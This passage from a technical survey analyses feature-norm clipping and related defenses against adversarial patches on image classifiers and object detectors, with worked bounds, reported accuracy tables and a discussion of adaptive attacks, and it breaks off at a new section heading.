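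The guarantee applies only to L2 distance. With a radius of √300, or about 17.3, the vector (10, 10, 10) lies on the surface of the ball and doesn't move, while (9, 11, 11) moves to about (8.67, 10.60, 10.60). The L2 distance between the two vectors falls from 1.73 to 1.58, but the largest difference in any one channel grows from 1 to 1.33.

*Lipschitz Certificates for Layered Network Structures Driven by Averaged Activation Operators* (Combettes and Pesquet, 2019) uses this property of projections to study whole networks. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which it can multiply the distance between two inputs. Projection onto a fixed ball and ReLU both have a constant of 1. A layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix has a constant equal to the matrix's largest stretching factor. Multiplying the constants of all the layers gives an upper limit on the constant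 of the whole network.

A known Lipschitz constant yields a certificate, a proof that no perturbation below a certain size can change the answer. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) give the certified radius for L2 perturbations as the gap between the two highest class scores divided by √2 times the Lipschitz constant. Inserting a fixed norm limit between two layers does not change the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants, because the projection leaves vectors inside the ball unchanged and so still has a constant of exactly 1.

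The product of the layers' worst-case amplification factors is usually very large. If each of 20 layers can double a difference, the product is 1,048,576. A gap of 10 between the two highest scores then guarantees an unchanged prediction only for perturbations with an L2 norm below 0.0000067. The network may be far less sensitive, because its sensitivity reaches the product only if the worst direction of every layer lines up with the worst direction of the next. Even for small networks with three layers of random weights, Combettes and Pesquet found a valid bound that averaged only 45% of the product.

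Designers who want useful certificates constrain every layer, not just the size of a few feature maps. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018) also changes training by adding √2 times the desired radius times the Lipschitz constant to the score of every wrong class, so the network has to learn to score the correct class higher by at least that much. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, built image classifiers with one to two billion parameters in which every layer has a Lipschitz constant of 1. Inserting a norm limit into an ordinary trained network provides neither the constraint on every layer nor the margin training.

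### How far a few clipped positions can move the answer

A fixed ball gives a more useful bound if the limit applies just before pooling and the patch can reach only some of the positions. Suppose the network averages *n* feature vectors, all within a radius *r*, and the attacker can replace *k* of them. Two vectors in a ball can be at most 2*r* apart. If ReLU has removed all negative values, they can be at most √2 × *r* apart, because two vectors without negative entries never form an angle of more than 90 degrees. Let *D* be the length of the difference between the weight vectors of the two classes. The gap between their scores can then change by at most

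(*k*/*n*) × √2 × *r* × *D*

The original answer is safe against every wrong class for which the clean gap exceeds this bound. No such bound exists without a norm limit, because a single vector could be arbitrarily long.

How often this happens depends on how well the clean features separate the classes. Let *m* be the mean length of the clean vectors after the projection, and *s* the share of that length that favors the correct class over its rival, measured along the difference between their weight vectors. Ignoring the constants, the clean gap is *s* × *m* × *D*, so the bound certifies the answer if *k*/*n* is less than *s* × *m*/(√2 × *r*). The table gives the largest number of positions, out of 49, that an attacker could control with the answer still certified.

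| Share of length favoring the correct class | *r* = 1.25*m* | *r* = 2*m* | *r* = 4*m* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13 | 8 | 4 |
| 0.3 | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

A tighter limit can certify more but alters more of the clean features. For a standard ResNet-50, however, the bound cannot certify any image at any radius. *PatchGuard* gives the full receptive field as 483 by 483 pixels. It extends about 241 pixels in each direction from its center, so a patch anywhere in an image 224 pixels wide can affect all 49 positions, at least slightly. With *k* = *n*, the bound is √2 × *r* × *D*, but the clean gap can never exceed *r* × *D* because no vector is longer than *r*.

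A certificate of this kind therefore requires a network with small receptive fields. In BagNet, a modified ResNet, each feature depends on a square of only 9, 17 or 33 pixels on a side, depending on the version. Clipped BagNet, an earlier defense that *PatchGuard* uses for comparison, passes each position's class scores through a function that keeps them between −1 and 1. At each position the attacker controls, the wrong class can then outscore the correct one by at most 2. If the patch reaches *k* positions and the correct class leads by more than 2*k* on the rest, the patch cannot change the answer. *DetectorGuard* (2021) uses clipping for the same purpose to protect object detectors. It finds the lowest score a class can receive by setting all the features within reach of the patch to zero.

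Even with small receptive fields, clipping certified few ImageNet photographs. The version with 17-pixel fields has 676 positions, and a patch covering 1% of the image can affect about 25 of them, so the correct class needs a total lead of more than 50 over the remaining positions. According to *PatchGuard*, Clipped BagNet classified 49.5% of clean images correctly but certified only 13.4% against a patch of that size and 3.1% against a patch covering 3% of the image. The defense that *PatchGuard* proposes, which finds and removes the most suspicious region, certified 32.3% against the smaller patch and 19.7% against the larger one. The two defenses were also trained differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of removal. However, removing a malicious feature stops it from counting against the correct class, while clipping only limits how much it counts.

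A failure to certify does not mean that an attack exists. As Brau and colleagues point out, a model can be hard to fool even when there is no way to prove it. FNC could still make patches much weaker in practice, but only experiments can show by how much.

### Turning a vector, and restoring its size

Within the norm limit, the attacker can still change a vector's direction. The vectors (4, 3) and (3, 4) both have length 5, so a limit of 5 leaves both unchanged, yet they favor different classes.

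Later layers can also undo the reduction in size. If a limit shortens a vector to (0, 5) and the next layer multiplies the second channel by 3, the result is (0, 15), close to the (0, 16) that the patch produced in the toy network. Batch normalization can have a similar effect. If clipping halves every value in a channel and the defender then updates the stored mean and standard deviation, both halve too, and the normalized values are the same as before clipping.

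Multiplying all feature vectors by the same factor cannot restore the patch's advantage over the rest of the image. If clipping reduces the ratio of norms at two positions from 10:1 to 2:1, uniform rescaling leaves it at 2:1. To regain the advantage, the attacker needs features that later layers amplify more strongly than those of the genuine object. Only pooling and the classifier follow the last FNC layer, so the patch cannot lengthen individual vectors after that point.

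### What the clipped vector's gradient keeps

The mathematics of clipping also determines which changes an adaptive attacker can find by following gradients. For a vector *f* outside a fixed ball, the clipped vector is *r* × *f*/‖*f*‖. Split a small change to *f* into a radial part, which points along *f*, and a perpendicular part. Clipping removes the radial part entirely and multiplies the perpendicular part by *r*/‖*f*‖:

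change in clipped vector = (*r*/‖*f*‖) × (change in *f* − its radial part)

Clipping to a norm of 5 shortens the vector (6, 8) to (3, 4). Adding (0.03, 0.04) to the original vector only makes it longer, so the clipped vector stays at (3, 4). Adding (−0.04, 0.03) instead changes its direction, and the clipped vector moves by about (−0.02, 0.015), half the length of the added vector.

Yu and colleagues give the smaller gradient as one reason FNC works. They mapped how strongly each pixel influences the final features and found that, with FNC, the pixels under the patch had much less influence than those around it. At a given point in the attacker's search, each change to the patch therefore achieves less. But if the gradient shrinks by the same factor everywhere, an attack that uses only the gradient's sign takes the same step as before.

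The L2 projection is easier to test with gradient-based attacks than a cap on single activations. Once an activation exceeds its cap, small changes to it have no effect, so its gradient is zero. If a patch pushes every relevant activation above its cap, a gradient-based attack can stall even though a better patch exists. With the L2 projection, the attacker keeps a useful gradient unless only the vector's length can change. A failed white-box attack on an L2 limit is therefore somewhat stronger evidence of robustness than a failed attack on capped activations.

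### A limit that moves with the image

FNC sets its limit at a multiple α of the mean norm of the current feature map, so the proof for a fixed ball does not apply to it. A calculation from the FNC formula shows that FNC can enlarge a change to its input. If a map has two positions whose vectors have norms 1 and 5, and α is 1, the limit is the mean, 3, and FNC outputs norms of 1 and 3. If an attacker lengthens the first vector by 0.2, the mean rises to 3.1 and the output norms become 1.2 and 3.1. The second output vector grows by 0.1 even though the attacker changed only the first input vector. The total L2 change in the output is √(0.2² + 0.1²), or about 0.224, which is larger than the input change of 0.2.

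For α = 1, the formula implies that one FNC layer can increase an L2 difference by a factor of at most 2/√3, or about 1.155. Three vectors with norms 1, 5 and 5 reach this limit if the attacker lengthens the first by 0.4 and the others by 0.1 each, which turns an input change of about 0.42 into an output change of about 0.49. Across the 16 blocks of a ResNet-50, such factors could multiply to about 10 in the worst case. The layers in between can amplify a difference much more, but adding FNC can still slightly worsen a Lipschitz bound, whereas adding a fixed ball never does.

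Yu and colleagues leave this effect out of their analysis of the gradient. In their formula, lengthening one vector lengthens each clipped vector by a fraction α/*n* of the added length, and they treat this fraction as approximately zero. With 49 positions and α = 1, it is about 2%. The approximation is reasonable for any single pair of positions, but if FNC clips 25 vectors, together they gain about half as much length as the attacker added.

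The moving limit is a much greater weakness when a patch affects many positions. The following figures are calculated from the formula, not measured, and assume that the patch gives *k* of the 49 vectors a norm of 10 while the rest have a norm of 1. The last column uses a fixed limit of 1.2 instead of FNC.

| Positions under the patch's control | Patch's share of summed norms, no limit | After one FNC layer, α = 1 | After a fixed limit of 1.2 |
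|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 2% | 2% |
| 5 | 53% | 18% | 12% |
| 10 | 72% | 42% | 24% |
| 15 | 82% | 62% | 35% |
| 25 | 91% | 85% | 56% |

With one long vector, FNC does as well as the fixed limit. With 15 long vectors, the mean rises to about 3.76, so FNC leaves each of them almost four times as long as a clean vector, and the patch's share falls only from about 82% to 62%. If more FNC layers followed and nothing else changed the map between them, a second layer would reduce the share to 45% and a third to 36%. The share would never fall below 31%, which is the fraction of positions the patch controls.

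A share of 31% can still be enough to change the prediction. If the 15 patch vectors point entirely in the direction that favors the target class, the other 34 need, on average, at least 44% of their length in the opposite direction to cancel them (15/34 ≈ 0.44). They may fall short when the object is small or the scene is cluttered, because FNC can equalize the weight of each position but cannot make the genuine positions favor the same class.

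These calculations are consistent with Zhang and colleagues' tests on person detectors, in which FNC lost its advantage once adaptive patches were 1.5 times as wide and high. The calculations do not prove why this happened, because a detector handles its features differently from a classifier with global average pooling.

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025), however, compared many defenses and found that those targeting a general property of patches were relatively resistant to adaptive attacks. One of them, Zmask, looks for abnormally strong features. The paper's explanation is that an attacker who avoids such features also loses much of the patch's effect. The derivation by Yu and colleagues supports this for patches that reach few positions. As a patch reaches more positions, the change it needs at each one approaches the 71% that an evenly spread attack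 requires, and the attacker loses less by staying below the limit.

### Concentrated weights and sensitive directions

Reducing what a network can represent does not always make it more robust. Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, studied networks that are easy to compress because a few parts of each weight matrix dominate the rest. These parts can be rows, which correspond to neurons or channels, or directions that the matrix stretches much more than others. An engineer can delete the weak parts with little loss of accuracy, which reduces the computation needed to run the network. But such a network also has a few directions in which a small change to the image produces a large change in the features, and an attacker can exploit them.

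The stretching factors of a matrix are its singular values. The largest is its L2 Lipschitz constant, and the square root of the sum of their squares is its Frobenius norm, a measure of the overall size of the weights. A matrix with singular values 5, 5, 5 and 5 has a Frobenius norm of 10, as does one with 10, 0, 0 and 0. The second is easier to compress but can amplify a perturbation twice as much. Barsbey and colleagues express the relationship as a bound:

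largest singular value ≤ ((1 − ε)/(1 − β)) × (√*h*/*k*) × (Frobenius norm)

Here *h* is the width of the layer and *k* the number of dominant singular values. The share of the total outside these *k* is ε, and β is the relative drop from the largest to the *k*th. For the even matrix, *k* is 4 and the bound is 5, which is exact. For the concentrated matrix, *k* is 1 and the bound is 20, twice the true value. Such bounds were then combined across layers, with a correction for how well the dominant directions of neighboring layers line up. In a set of small networks of varying compressibility, the resulting prediction correlated at 0.947 with the measured gap between the losses on attacked and clean images.

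In one experiment, the researchers trained a network with a single hidden layer of 400 units to recognize handwritten digits. They made its weights more compressible by concentrating them in fewer dominant directions, while holding the Frobenius norm constant. As compressibility increased, adversarial accuracy fell sharply. The attacks lined up more closely with the dominant directions, and the change they caused in the features grew relative to the length of the clean features. Yu and colleagues measured the same kind of ratio under patches, but at one position instead of over the whole representation. Larger convolutional networks and transformers also lost robustness, and the loss persisted under adversarial training.

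Concentrated weights also made universal perturbations (single perturbations that work on many images) more effective. Increasing the overall scale of the weights made the network more vulnerable to perturbations tailored to each image, but not to universal ones. A universal perturbation requires a direction to which the network is sensitive whatever the image shows, and a few dominant directions in the weights provide one.

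None of these experiments limits the norm of activations, so they do not show that FNC or a fixed ball would make a network less robust. A norm limit reduces the range of the features but leaves the weights unchanged, so it neither creates nor removes sensitive directions. Suppose a clean feature vector is (5, 0), and a perturbation of length 0.5 acts only on the second feature. If the weights multiply the perturbation by 2, the vector becomes (5, 1), and if they multiply it by 10, the vector becomes (5, 5). Limiting the norm to 5 shortens these vectors to about (4.90, 0.98) and (3.54, 3.54) but does not change their directions, which remain about 11 and 45 degrees from the clean vector.

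Barsbey and colleagues found one remedy that resembles a norm limit on weights instead of activations. During training, they penalized differences in size among the largest 5% of each layer's filters, the sets of weights that each produce one channel. This penalty, together with a change in how they chose which filters to delete, helped the compressed networks keep more of their accuracy on both clean and attacked images. FNC similarly evens out the lengths of feature vectors across positions, but only after the weights have amplified the perturbation.

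## Authors' own tests against adversarial patches

Yu and colleagues tested FNC on four image classifiers and always optimized the patch against the network with FNC in place. A ResNet-50 classified almost no attacked ImageNet photographs correctly without FNC and about three in five with it. However, nearly all the tests assumed an attacker who uses one small patch to cause one particular wrong answer.

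### The networks and the attacks

Three of the classifiers, ResNet-50, Inception-V3 and MobileNet-V2, sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. The fourth, a 110-layer ResNet, sorts CIFAR-10 images into ten. Yu and colleagues took trained networks and added an FNC layer after every main block. The patch covered 5% of an ImageNet photograph, or about 50 by 50 pixels in a 224 by 224 image. For CIFAR-10, the FNS code by jschenthu uses a patch covering 10% of the image, about 10 by 10 pixels, and the 2021 tests probably did the same.

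They ran two attacks, AdvP and LaVAN. AdvP, the original method of Brown and colleagues, maximizes the network's log probability for the target class. LaVAN maximizes the gap between the target class's score and the original class's. The two differ most on images where the patch already fools the network. With only two classes, widening the gap from 0 to 10 raises the AdvP objective by 0.69, and widening it from 10 to 20 raises it by less than 0.0001. Each step raises the LaVAN objective by 10, so LaVAN keeps widening the gap after the patch has fooled the network. The target class was "toaster" on ImageNet and "dog" on CIFAR-10.

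Yu and colleagues ran the same attacks against four other defenses:

- Digital Watermarking (DW) erases the parts of the image that most affect the network's answer.
- Local Gradient Smoothing (LGS) suppresses areas where neighboring pixels differ sharply.
- PatchGuard removes a suspicious region of the feature map.
- Defense against Occlusion Attacks (DOA) is a form of adversarial training, which trains the network on simulated patches.

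They adapted the attack to each defense. For example, the attacker's optimization for LGS included the smoothing step. DW has steps without a usable gradient, so they approximated one. They chose this over a test with an uninformed attacker because anyone can easily reproduce these defenses and design a patch against them.

### Accuracy with and without clipping

| Network | Defense | Clean accuracy | Under AdvP | Under LaVAN |
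|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | None | 76.1% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| ResNet-50 | FNC, α = 1.0 | 72.4% | 58.6% | 58.3% |
| ResNet-50 | FNC, α = 1.1 | 73.3% | 59.6% | 59.5% |
| Inception-V3 | None | 77.9% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Inception-V3 | FNC, α = 1.0 | 71.6% | 58.7% | 58.8% |
| Inception-V3 | FNC, α = 1.1 | 74.3% | 59.6% | 59.0% |
| MobileNet-V2 | None | 71.6% | 4.7% | 4.8% |
| MobileNet-V2 | FNC, α = 1.0 | 64.1% | 51.9% | 52.0% |
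| MobileNet-V2 | FNC, α = 1.1 | 65.5% | 49.5% | 48.9% |
| ResNet-110 (CIFAR-10) | None | 94.1% | 28.1% | 27.2% |
| ResNet-110 (CIFAR-10) | FNC, α = 1.2 | 92.7% | 54.7% | 54.9% |

On ResNet-50 with α = 1.1, FNC cut the strength of AdvP from 75.8 points to 13.7 and lowered clean accuracy by 2.8 points. Some of the remaining 13.7 points may be due to the patch hiding part of the picture, as any sticker of that size would, rather than to its pattern. Clean accuracy fell more on MobileNet-V2, by 6.1 points at α = 1.1 and by 7.5 at α = 1.0.

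MobileNet-V2 is also the only network in the table where the choice of α involves a tradeoff between clean accuracy and accuracy under attack. Raising α from 1.0 to 1.1 gained 1.4 points of clean accuracy and lost 2.4 to 3.1 points under attack. On the two larger networks, the higher value was better on every measure. Choosing between these two settings after seeing the results would inflate the reported accuracy slightly, by no more than about 3 points.

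FNC helped much less on CIFAR-10. It roughly doubled adversarial accuracy, but the attack still lowered the defended network's accuracy by 38 points. One likely reason is that the patches probably covered twice the share of the image, though the network and dataset also differed.

The next table sets FNC beside the other defenses, all under LaVAN.

| Defense | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked |
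|---|---|---|---|---|
| LGS | 69.8% | 0.6% | 91.7% | 35.0% |
| DW | 42.4% | 32.7% | 49.1% | 33.7% |
| PatchGuard, window of 4 | 67.0% | 31.6% | 92.5% | 54.9% |
| DOA | Not run | Not run | 93.4% | 44.8% |
| FNC | 73.3% | 59.5% | 92.7% | 54.9% |
| FNC with DOA | Not run | Not run | 91.9% | 67.3% |

(The ImageNet columns are for ResNet-50, with α = 1.1 for FNC.)

The LGS row is a useful check on the attack's strength. LGS relies on patches having sharp contrasts between neighboring pixels, but a patch can work without them. Once the optimization took the smoothing into account, it found patches that left the defended ResNet-50 with 0.6% accuracy. This makes the attack's failure against FNC more informative, although an attack can defeat one defense and still be too weak for another.

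The comparison with PatchGuard is less fair. PatchGuard was meant for networks with small receptive fields, where a patch can reach only a few positions, but Yu and colleagues applied it to ordinary networks. If its window is 4 by 4 positions, it covers about a third of ResNet-50's last feature map. PatchGuard did as well as FNC on CIFAR-10. FNC's 28-point lead on ImageNet shows that it is the better choice for keeping an ordinary ResNet-50, but gives little evidence of how PatchGuard performs on the networks it was designed for.

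Combining FNC with DOA gave the strongest CIFAR-10 result. Under LaVAN, DOA alone added 17.6 points of adversarial accuracy, FNC alone added 27.7, and the two together added 40.1, most of the 45.3 they would have added if their benefits did not overlap. Yu and colleagues attribute DOA's smaller gain to the difference between the simulated patches used in training and the real ones. They did not run DOA on ImageNet because the training requires too much computation.

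### Other targets, other shapes and a patch for one image

Further tests varied one factor at a time, all using the LaVAN attack, ResNet-50 and a patch covering 5% of the image. The baseline of 58.3% matches the main result for α = 1.0.

| Patch | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|
| Square, target "toaster" | 58.3% |
| Square, target "black swan" | 57.5% |
| Square, target "water jug" | 63.3% |
| Square, target "paper towel" | 55.7% |
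| Twice as wide as high | 58.1% |
| Four times as wide as high | 55.4% |
| Optimized for a single image | 50.6% |

The result varied by up to 7.6 points depending on the target. An attacker who only wants the network to be wrong would choose the most effective target or use no target. *PatchGuard* notes that untargeted attacks are easier to launch and therefore harder to defend against, and its evaluation assumes an untargeted attacker.

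Elongated patches test the explanation for why FNC works. A patch that is long relative to the image spreads its influence further, so FNC should help less against it. When the patch was four times as wide as it was high (about 100 by 25 pixels, or 45% of the image's width), accuracy fell by 2.9 points, a small drop in the predicted direction. But the patch still covered 5% of the image. A square patch of the same width would cover 20% and spread its influence in both directions, so this result is only weak evidence that FNC would work as well against larger patches.

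The largest drop in accuracy, 7.7 points, came from patches that Yu and colleagues optimized for one image at a time. Such a patch has to work at any position in its image, but not in other images. The derivation behind FNC assumes that a patch changes the features in nearly the same way whatever the image shows, which no longer holds when the patch is tailored to one image. Yu and colleagues write that why the drop was so small needs further investigation. One possible reason is that even a tailored patch must overpower the object from a small area, which is the part of the argument that doesn't depend on universality.

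An attacker who knows both the scene and the exact place for the sticker has even more freedom. Someone targeting a camera above a fixed doorway would be in roughly this position. None of the patches in the table had this advantage, and none combined the most effective target, the elongated shape and the single image.

### When the object itself has weak features

FNC never lengthens short vectors, so it can fail when the true object produces short ones. Yu and colleagues show one such failure on a picture of chocolate sauce. Clipping suppressed the long vectors under the patch, but the network still gave the wrong answer. They suggest that the sauce has too little visible texture to produce strong features.

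A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose that 12 of the 49 positions in a feature map show the object and 6 show the patch with vectors of length 10. The other 31 have length 1 and favor neither class. If the object's vectors have length 2, the mean length is 2.35. One FNC layer with α = 1 then reduces the patch's total contribution from 60 to 14.1, below the object's 24, so the attack fails. If the object's vectors have length 0.5, the mean is 1.98. The patch's total is then 11.9 after the layer, above the object's 6, so the attack succeeds.

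In the second case, the background accounts for much of the limit, which is four times the length of the object's own vectors. A lower α would help against the patch here, since it would also shorten the background's vectors. At α = 0.5, the patch's total would be 5.9, just below the object's 6. But on most other images, a limit that low would remove much of the difference between an object and its surroundings.

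For most images, the measurements support the intended mechanism. Yu and colleagues measured how much the features changed under the patch, relative to the mean length of the clean features. FNC lowered this ratio in the layers they examined, and the reduction accumulated with depth. In the successful examples, the features of the real object dominated the classification again.

### From clipping to suppressing

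Yu and colleagues published FNS online in 2023 and in print in January 2025. Besides the exponential and Gaussian variants, they added tests on object detection. According to jschenthu's instructions, the patch for the VOC07 dataset covers 8% of an image resized to 416 by 416 pixels, or a square of about 118 by 118. Object detectors matter here because many realistic patch attacks, such as a printed pattern that hides a person, target them.

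The ImageNet tests used the same three networks, two attacks and 5% patch as before. The CIFAR-10 tests were run with and without DOA. Each attack was run on the network with its suppression layers in place. The instructions list settings but not accuracies, so they don't show whether the new variants beat plain clipping.

If FNS-E and FNS-G do shrink the longest vectors to almost nothing, they also make testing harder. With FNC, a patch that produces a very long vector keeps some influence, and the attacker can still use the gradient to find which way to turn the vector. Under a Gaussian curve, the same vector and its gradient might both come out close to zero. An optimization that starts there could stall even though a patch that produces vectors of moderate length would work. A convincing test of FNS-G would therefore need several starting points, or a first stage that shortens the vectors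 to the limit.

### Finding the patch and removing it

Other defenses use the same large activations to find the patch and remove it. In the toy network from the beginning, clipping left the dog channel ahead by 2.75 to 2. Setting the whole feature vector under the patch to zero would leave the dog channel ahead by 2.75 to 0.75. Zeroing the same position in the clean image would give the same two averages, because the content of that position no longer affects them. But such a defense could remove the wrong position, or remove a real object from a clean picture.

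In networks with small receptive fields, PatchGuard classifies every position separately, looks for a group of positions with abnormally strong evidence for a class, and masks it. *PatchGuard* describes a dilemma for the attacker, because strong malicious features get masked and features weak enough to escape the mask have too little effect. For some images, the method can prove that no patch up to a given size, at any location, can change the correct prediction.

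Such a proof makes the choice of attack irrelevant, which is a great advantage over the FNC tests. The certified accuracy on ImageNet was 19.7% for a patch covering 3% of the pixels, far below FNC's 59.6% for a larger patch. But the certified figure is a lower bound on true adversarial accuracy, whereas FNC's is an upper bound, because there may be stronger patches than the ones Yu and colleagues found.

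The proof assumes that the attacker changes only one contiguous region and that the defender knows an upper limit on its size. FNC doesn't need to know this limit. The small receptive fields also reduce accuracy on clean images, which is why the method certifies so little on ImageNet. Even a modest guarantee is an improvement, though, because on an ordinary, undefended ResNet-50, patches covering 3% of the pixels caused errors on 99.9% of ImageNet images and 95.5% of CIFAR-10 images.

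*Defending From Physically-Realizable Adversarial Attacks Through Internal Over-Activation Analysis* (Rossolini, Nesti and colleagues, 2022) introduces Z-Mask, a defense that keeps the ordinary network. Z-Mask is designed to locate a patch and black out its pixels before the network processes the image again. It first compares each activation with the mean and standard deviation of its channel on clean images. An activation of 5 in a channel with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 gets a Z-score of 6, meaning it is six standard deviations above the mean.

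Isolated high scores also occur in clean images, so Z-Mask averages the scores over an area. For example, averaging over a 3 by 3 square reduces a lone 6 surrounded by zeros to 0.67, while a square filled with sixes stays at 6. Z-Mask itself uses several much larger windows. It then combines the results from early layers, which show the patch's outline precisely but also respond to harmless objects, with those from deep layers, which are blurrier but better at distinguishing patches from harmless objects. If the combined score exceeds a threshold, Z-Mask applies the mask.

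Rossolini and colleagues tested the defense on object detection and on semantic segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel. They scored detection by average precision (AP), averaged over classes and several overlap thresholds. They scored segmentation by mean intersection over union, which divides the area shared by the predicted and true regions of a class by the total area the two cover, then averages over classes. The table shows these scores for the largest patches, which are 200 by 200 pixels for detection and cover about 8.6% of the image for segmentation.

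| Network | Clean, no defense | Random pattern, no defense | Attack, no defense | Attack, Z-Mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN (detection) | 35.7 | 30.8 | 16.4 | 30.0 |
| SSD (detection) | 26.4 | 21.5 | 7.2 | 20.5 |
| RetinaNet (detection) | 35.9 | 30.8 | 28.3 | 30.5 |
| DDRNet (segmentation) | 77.8 | 76.1 | 53.2 | 69.1 |
| BiseNet (segmentation) | 68.7 | 65.3 | 22.0 | 62.1 |
| ICNet (segmentation) | 78.5 | 74.6 | 43.0 | 74.7 |

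The right baseline is a patch with a random pattern, because no defense can recover what the patch hides. Against that baseline, Z-Mask removed nearly all the harm from the attack on five of the six networks and about 70% of it on DDRNet. It lowered scores on clean images by at most 1.1 points. The RetinaNet result is weak evidence, however, because the attack barely worked on that network even without the defense.

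Printed patches gave similar results. On more than 1,000 photographs with physical patches and 1,000 clean images, Z-Mask's score ranked an attacked photograph above a clean one about 98.6% of the time for Faster R-CNN and 98.7% for RetinaNet. However, a defense that detects patches well may still leave the model with poor predictions. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* found that the average precision (AP) of the attacked object is a better measure of a defense's performance than accuracy in detecting the patch.

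*Defending Physical Adversarial Attack on Object Detection via Adversarial Patch-Feature Energy* (Kim, Yu and Ro, 2022) presents APE, a method that lies between masking and clipping because it clips only inside suspicious regions. Chattopadhyay and colleagues describe its results as remarkably robust against digital patches and in the physical world, but give no figures. An advantage of clipping over masking here is that a false alarm weakens part of a genuine object instead of deleting it.

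Z-Mask finds the patch only after its effects have spread through the deep layers, so it needs a second pass. Rossolini, Biondi and Buttazzo (2023), in *Attention-Based Real-Time Defenses for Physical Adversarial Attacks in Vision Applications*, tried to detect the patch earlier in video. They found that patches strongly activate particular channels even in the first layers, but that the patch did not stand out when they summed all the channels and compared the total with a threshold. Their method, ACAT, learns from one frame which channels the patch activates and gives those channels more weight in the next.

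The finding is also relevant to FNC, because the length of a feature vector combines all the channels. In the first stage of an undefended ResNet-50, the patch changed the feature vectors by only about as much as their average length. If that change is concentrated in a few channels, limiting the length of the whole vector may do little to reduce it at that stage, and FNC would have most of its effect in later layers.

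### Patches built to avoid large activations

An attacker who knows that a defense looks for large activations can try to keep them small. Rossolini and colleagues tested this by optimizing patches both to cause errors and to reduce over-activation, varying the weight on each aim. The patches became less effective at causing errors as their activations fell. This is better evidence of a link between over-activation and effectiveness than measurements on ordinary patches, which are not optimized to keep activations low.

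The penalty used in these experiments rewards every reduction in activation, while a real attacker only has to stay below the threshold. A patch just under the threshold might do more harm than the results suggest.

Two further attacks targeted Z-Mask. Mask-Attack was designed to make the mask cover the wrong pixels, and Flag-Attack to keep the detection score below the threshold so that no mask would appear. Each attack combined this goal with the usual one of causing prediction errors, at eleven different weights. On DDRNet, neither attack lowered the segmentation score further than ordinary patches had, and patches that escaped detection completely were harmless. The same kind of attack did more damage at some weights against MaskNet, a defense that uses a second network to draw the mask.

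The attacker's formula in this design rewards errors on the unmasked image and, separately, a wrong mask, but it omits the attacker's actual goal, an error after masking. If a patch left half of itself uncovered and that half was enough to cause an error, the formula would not reward the combination. The last step of Z-Mask turns the mask into zeros and ones and has no useful gradient, but an attacker can optimize through the soft version that comes before it. FNC had the more direct test, since its patches targeted the defended network's final output.

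Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg (2025), in *SpaNN*, object to the fixed thresholds because an attacker can produce an image that looks ordinary at whichever value the defender chose. SpaNN instead marks the strong activations in an early layer at 20 thresholds, from 0 to 95% of the highest activation, and uses a small network to detect attacks from how the clusters of marked activations change between thresholds. For object detection, they optimized patches to avoid SpaNN as well, giving that goal seven different weights and making five patches at each. As the weight rose, the patches lost their effect on the object detector faster than SpaNN lost the ability to detect them.

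Two earlier methods look for different signs of a patch. Jedi looks for areas of high entropy in the pixels, and Themis for dense areas of strong activations in the first layer. The same patches reduced both methods' detection rates well below what their designers had reported for adaptive attacks, although Byrd Victorica and colleagues had optimized the patches only against SpaNN. An attack by a defense's designers can thus be weaker than one that other researchers optimized against a different defense.

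### What the FNC tests leave open

Optimizing the patches through FNC rules out the possibility that they failed only because they were made for a different network. It also let the attacker look for patterns that work better under clipping, such as ones that produce moderate feature norms at more positions. With patches covering 5% of the image, the lowest accuracy reported for the clipped ResNet-50 was 55.4% against universal patches and 50.6% against patches made for a single image.

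The optimization may have missed stronger patches. The main tables give one accuracy for each setting, without a range over repeated optimizations. This matters more if an attacker can choose among several patches. For example, if two patches each fool 40% of images, and 30% of images are fooled by both, either patch alone leaves 60% accuracy, but an attacker who can choose between them for each scene leaves only 50%. The four target classes are the closest thing to repeated runs in the published results, and their results differ enough to suggest that the first patch someone finds isn't always the strongest.

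The two losses are less of a concern, because results under AdvP and LaVAN differed by at most 0.6 points on every network with FNC, but by up to 5.5 points against PatchGuard on Inception-V3. However, both attacks aim for one fixed target class, so their similar results are little evidence of how FNC would perform against an untargeted loss. Neither loss is designed to spread the patch's effect over the feature map, though optimizing through the clipping layers already removes most of the benefit of producing a single long vector.

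The number of patches also matters. Byrd Victorica and colleagues found that Themis correctly told attacked ImageNet photographs from clean ones 97.7% of the time with a single effective patch, 63.9% with two and 57.8% with four. Themis covers one suspicious area at a time and checks whether the answer changes, which fails if another patch keeps the answer wrong. FNC avoids this problem because it doesn't search for patches, but several patches in different places lengthen more of the feature vectors and raise the mean that sets FNC's limit. Each of the four patches covered 32 by 32 pixels, for a total of about 8% of a standard ImageNet photograph, not far above the 5% in the FNC tests.

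Most of the uncertainty comes from patch size. The square patches in FNC's ImageNet tests all covered 5% of the image, so the tests didn't measure how quickly the protection fades as the patch grows. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* finds inconsistent and incomplete testing throughout this literature, so it compares 11 defenses against 13 attacks on a common set of 94,000 images. Zhang and colleagues later tested FNC on a person detector with adaptive patches of different sizes, and the protection did not hold up.

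## Experiments with small perturbations across the whole image

A faint perturbation spread over the whole image can change a channel's average while raising the feature norm at any one position much less than a patch would, so a norm limit has less to clip. To raise the average by 0.5, a patch that reaches one of 49 positions must add 24.5 there, while a whole-image perturbation can add 0.5 at every position. FNC may not clip this increase at all, because its limit rises with the mean norm. If the limit is instead fixed and set high enough to allow for unusual clean images, most vectors could grow by 20% without reaching it.

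Researchers have tried several ways to limit activations as a defense against small perturbations across the whole image, mostly on CIFAR-10 with each pixel value changed by at most 8/255. The simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), changes every pixel value by the full permitted amount in a single step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, so PGD-20 takes 20. Most of the reported gains shrank or vanished once the attacks improved.

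### A cap on every activation

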